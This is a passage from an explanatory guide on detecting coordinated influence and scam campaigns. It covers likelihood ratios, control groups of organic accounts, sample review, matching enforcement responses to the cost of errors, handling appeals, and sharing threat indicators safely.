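| None | 200 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| One in ten | About 10 | About 1 to 2 | 32% |
| All | 1 | 1 to 20 | 5% |

Before counting two matches separately, a defender should ask whether one supplier, such as a kit seller, an AI tool or a head office, could have provided both.

The prior odds matter just as much. In the earlier example of a million messages, a random pair starts at odds of about 1 in a million, and the same two matches would raise those odds only to 1 in 100, even if the matches were fully independent.

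### Comparing with ordinary accounts

Likelihood ratios depend on how often unrelated accounts match, which can be estimated from a control group of organic accounts. Without one, a study can reach a striking but unsupported conclusion. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used Twitter's public archive of government-linked campaigns to count how often one state's accounts retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to another's. It reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states, with case studies of Cuba and Venezuela and of Russia and Iran.

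In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on 26 campaigns from 16 countries, along with organic accounts that had discussed the same topics over the same period. They looked at direct contact through retweets and replies, and at five kinds of similarity: the same retweets, the same links, the same hashtags, similar wording, and retweets of the same source within ten seconds of its post.

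For direct contact, each account's score was the product of two fractions: the share of the account's retweets or replies that went to the other state's campaign, and the number of those retweets or replies divided by the number of posts in that campaign. An account that sends five of its ten retweets to a campaign with 100 posts scores 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. An account that sends five of its 1,000 retweets to a campaign with 10,000 posts scores 10,000 times less. The lower score is reasonable because a very active account is likely to come across a very large campaign by chance.

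The researchers then compared the campaign accounts with control accounts using the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether one group's tend to be higher. Egypt and the UAE, which share a dataset, had seemed connected to Qatar in the totals by state. The p-values for that connection were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, so the campaign accounts were behaving much as ordinary ones did. None of the 197 tests gave a significant result. Among the nine pairings that the paper lists as potentially coordinated, the lowest p-value was 0.39.

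These results remove the statistical evidence for cooperation between states, but they don't prove that the states acted separately. The Qatari campaign had only 29 accounts and the Bangladeshi one had 11, so the tests had little chance of detecting subtle cooperation. The method also compares whole groups, so the ranking would hardly have changed if 20 of the 3,898 Egyptian and Emirati accounts had deliberately helped Qatar. Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that choosing control accounts by hashtag can capture a conversation broader or narrower than the campaign's.

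Controls are most useful when they share the innocent cause the defender suspects. A suspicious fan group is best compared with other fans, and a set of planning objections with other letters from the same tool. Tightly linked groups also need such controls, because Iannucci and colleagues found them in nearly every network they tested, often with few or none of the operation's accounts in them.

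### Reviewing a sample and recording the conclusion

A human reviewer can notice what a similarity score misses, for example that a network of identical posts comes from a school raising money for a trip. Reviewers should check a random sample of the cluster's members, because checking only the most suspicious ones would make the cluster look guiltier than it is. They should also look separately at members connected to the rest by only one or two links, since chaining tends to add innocent accounts there. Mixing in control accounts without telling the reviewers shows how often they see a campaign where there isn't one.

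A small sample isn't enough to justify removing a large cluster. If a reviewer checks 30 random accounts and finds no innocent ones, the share of innocent accounts could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. In a cluster of 10,000, that is up to 950 innocent accounts. Checking 300 accounts without finding an innocent one lowers the limit to about 1%.

The written record should include separate answers on whether the items share a source, whether anyone is being deceived, and who is responsible. OpenAI, for example, disrupted the Bogus Bylines operation without identifying who was behind it. The record should also list the innocent explanations that remain and any evidence that would change the conclusion, because someone handling an appeal months later will need both.

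### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

A 91% probability that a group is a campaign may justify some responses but not others. A defender should act when the odds that the group is a campaign exceed the harm of acting wrongly divided by the harm of wrongly doing nothing. If removing an honest shop's account does 20 times as much harm as leaving up a fraudulent one, removal needs odds above 20 to 1. The thresholds in this table are invented, and the right ones would depend on the type of abuse.

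| Response | What innocent people lose if it is wrong | Odds needed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Some privacy | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Slower distribution | Reach, perhaps without knowing why | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Warning to recipients | Customers' or readers' trust | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Removal | Account, audience and possibly income | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Public attribution | Reputation, which a correction may not restore | 100 to 1 | 99% |

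With these numbers, the items that share a script and an independent payment route have odds of 10 to 1, which justifies slowing their distribution and adding a warning, but not removing them. The items that got both the script and the payment route from one kit have odds of 1 to 20, which justifies only watching them more closely.

A defender can reduce the harm from a mistake by choosing a milder response. A warning can describe the scam, such as a recruiter who asks for a deposit, without accusing a particular sender. Limiting how many strangers a new account can message each day slows a scammer and rarely affects anyone else. If an operator has hijacked real people's accounts, the platform can return them to their owners instead of deleting them. When victims are losing money, waiting does more harm, so weaker evidence can justify a temporary block.

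An acceptable average error rate can hide high error rates for some groups. In the Telegram experiment, for example, errors were uneven across political channels. A platform should therefore measure errors for each group before choosing a threshold, or its removals may silence some political views far more than others.

Public attribution also needs separate evidence of who the operator is, which matching scripts seldom provide.

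### Appeals

Defenders decide about groups, so one member's successful appeal can affect the others. Suppose a platform removes 50 sellers for using the same page design, and one seller shows that a freelance designer sold it to all of them. The evidence against the other 49 is now weaker, so the platform should review the whole group again, even if none of the others has appealed.

People can contest a decision only if they know the reason for it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals and accept complaints, and it bars them from deciding those complaints by software alone. But the duty to explain does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content. If a platform mistakes a seller for part of a spam campaign, that mistake may leave the seller without the explanation needed to challenge it.

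A real campaign operator can also learn from an explanation what to change. A platform can limit this by describing the type of evidence, such as shared payment details, without giving the exact rule. Documents are a weaker safeguard than they were, since the Cambodian network that OpenAI investigated used ChatGPT to forge passports. Confirmation from a third party, such as a franchise's head office, is harder to fake.

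A small number of appeals does not show that there were few mistakes. Operators can abandon lost accounts, but honest people who seldom log in or don't expect a reply may do the same. In the California case, 167 of the 172 people the agency contacted never answered.

### Sharing and publishing indicators

Companies can see more of a campaign by exchanging indicators, which are identifying details such as domains, wallet addresses and phone numbers. The investigations of the Cambodian network and the Kenyan campaign began with leads from other companies.

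Privacy limits what companies can exchange. Kang and colleagues point out that organisations, especially government agencies, must protect the contents of emails and the identities of senders and recipients, but miss wider patterns if they work alone. Their phishing system therefore uses only web addresses and public information about the sites. Even a web address can identify a victim if the scammer has put a personal code or email address in the link, so the organisation sharing it should remove that part beforehand.

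Hashing is often not enough to hide personal details. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. Some cryptographic methods let two companies learn which entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

Shared indicators can also make weak evidence look strong. If three companies block a domain because of one report, a fourth may count the three blocks as independent findings. Each indicator should therefore include its original source, date and confidence level. It should also have an expiry date, because an internet address that hosted a scam in March may belong to an honest customer by June.

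Publishing an indicator warns the public and lets other defenders search for it, but operators can read it too. Mannocci and colleagues note that long-running state campaigns adapt as countermeasures improve. Signals that are easy to change lose the most value when published. A published phrase may disappear from the next day's messages, while an operator whose bank account is being traced has to open another. Fast removals also help operators, because one who loses accounts within minutes of posting can experiment to find out what triggered the detector. Removing accounts in batches, some time after detection, makes this harder but leaves the accounts running in the meantime.

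Secrecy has a drawback too, because outsiders can't correct errors they can't examine. Pantè and colleagues could test the claim about thirteen states only because Wang and colleagues had published their method and Twitter had released the accounts. A platform can release the data from a finished operation after a delay, and share signals that are still in use with other defenders only.
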